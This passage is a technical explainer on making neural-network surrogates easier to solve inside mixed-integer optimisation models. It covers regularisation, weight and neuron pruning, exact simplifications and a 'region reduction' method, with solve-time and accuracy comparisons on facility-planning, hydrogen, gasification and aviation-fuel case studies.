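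Xiao and colleagues' tanh term barely helped, probably because wide bounds put neurons on the flat part of the tanh curve. The factory's neuron is on that flat part, since the product of its lower and upper bounds, l·u, is −24.

Tsay also tested a planning problem that chooses which of 50 facilities to open before customer demand is known. A network with five hidden layers predicts the distribution of later delivery costs. The width term reduced its unstable neurons from 125 to 19, cut the solve time from 702 to 0.19 seconds, and slightly lowered the test error. With L1 regularisation of the same strength, the problem solved even faster on a three-layer network, in 0.03 seconds, but only because the network had become nearly constant. Its test error was ten times higher, so solve times are informative only alongside accuracy.

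### Pruning

Lastrucci and colleagues trained 1,040 networks to compare ways of removing weights or whole neurons. They repeatedly removed a quarter of the remaining weights or neurons and retrained the network each time. One method removed the smallest weights, and another removed the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. A third also removed neurons but added a penalty during training that pushed all of a neuron's weights towards zero together.

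Gurobi could not optimise unpruned networks with about 200,000 parameters within two hours. With the special penalty, removing 60% of the neurons made them solvable. Without it, 80% of the neurons or 99% of the individual weights had to be removed. Removing individual weights is less effective because a binary variable disappears only when its neuron has lost all its inputs or outputs. Removing 80% of the weights eliminated between 13% and 32% of the binary variables, while removing 60% of the neurons eliminated 56% to 61%.

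They also modelled a plant that makes hydrogen from natural gas. The optimiser sets the ratio of gas to steam and how much gas bypasses the reactor, to maximise the share of hydrogen while keeping nitrogen at or below 34%. Gurobi often reached the two-hour limit on problems containing large networks with little or no pruning. After enough pruning, it solved them in seconds or less, and the average prediction error mostly stayed below 1%. HiGHS, an open-source solver, showed the same pattern.

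Pruning 99% of the weights raised the error of the smallest deep networks by up to 70 percentage points. Pruning also takes extra training time, so it is most useful when the user will optimise over the same network repeatedly. For a single run, mild pruning or none may be better.

### Simplifying a finished network

Exact transformations simplify the network without changing its function, so they don't reduce accuracy. A program can delete inactive neurons. It can also remove a neuron that has no incoming weights left, because its output is constant and can be included in the next layer's biases. Always-active neurons can be merged when one is a linear function of the others. For example, if two of them output x + 3 and 2·x + 6, the program can remove the second after adding twice its outgoing weights to those of the first. The number of such neurons limits the gains, and surrogates have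 few stable neurons.

Plate and colleagues' 2026 method, region reduction, accepts small errors in order to go further. It runs the network on many sample inputs and then does the following:

1. If a neuron is active on at most 10% of the samples, lower its bias until it is inactive on all of them, then delete it.
2. If two neurons in a layer have almost proportional outputs, apart from a constant, merge them.
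3. If a neuron is active on at least 90% of the samples, raise its bias until it is always active on them, and fix its binary variable at 1.

The method skips neurons that would need a large shift and adjusts the next layer's biases to cancel the average error. It requires no retraining.

The next table covers networks with eight layers of 30 neurons that model biomass gasification. Each row is an average over five networks, with a two-hour limit on each solve. The student is a smaller network trained to copy the original. Total time includes simplifying the network but not training the original.

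| Network | Average error | Solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0011 | 0 of 5 | 7,200 s |
| Region-reduced | 0.0022 | 5 of 5 | 154 s |
| With 20% of neurons pruned | 0.0060 | 5 of 5 | 3,602 s |
| Student | 0.0029 | 3 of 5 | 21,305 s |
| Original, trained with L1 regularisation | 0.0012 | 5 of 5 | 19 s |

Region reduction is the best of the three ways to simplify the trained network, but L1 regularisation during the original training was even faster and more accurate. Region reduction is therefore most useful when the network cannot be retrained.

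The number of linear regions also doesn't seem to fully explain the difficulty. In Plate and colleagues' tests on a function of two inputs, L1 regularisation raised the average number of regions from 6,717 to 8,560, yet Gurobi's solve time fell from 147 to 10 seconds. Tighter bounds probably mattered more than the number of regions.

Their largest test was a plan for producing aviation fuel, with three networks embedded in a model that already had 5,325 continuous and 45 binary variables. The networks add 200 binary variables when each has one hidden layer. For networks trained with L1 regularisation, region reduction cut solution time by about 40% with one hidden layer and 50% with two, and the total cost stayed within 1% of the reference on average.

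Simplifying the network also made two problem instances infeasible. One network predicts the shares of 30 products, which must add up to one, and the model calculates the last share as the remainder. If the simplified network slightly overestimates the other 29 shares, the remainder becomes negative and no plan satisfies the constraints.
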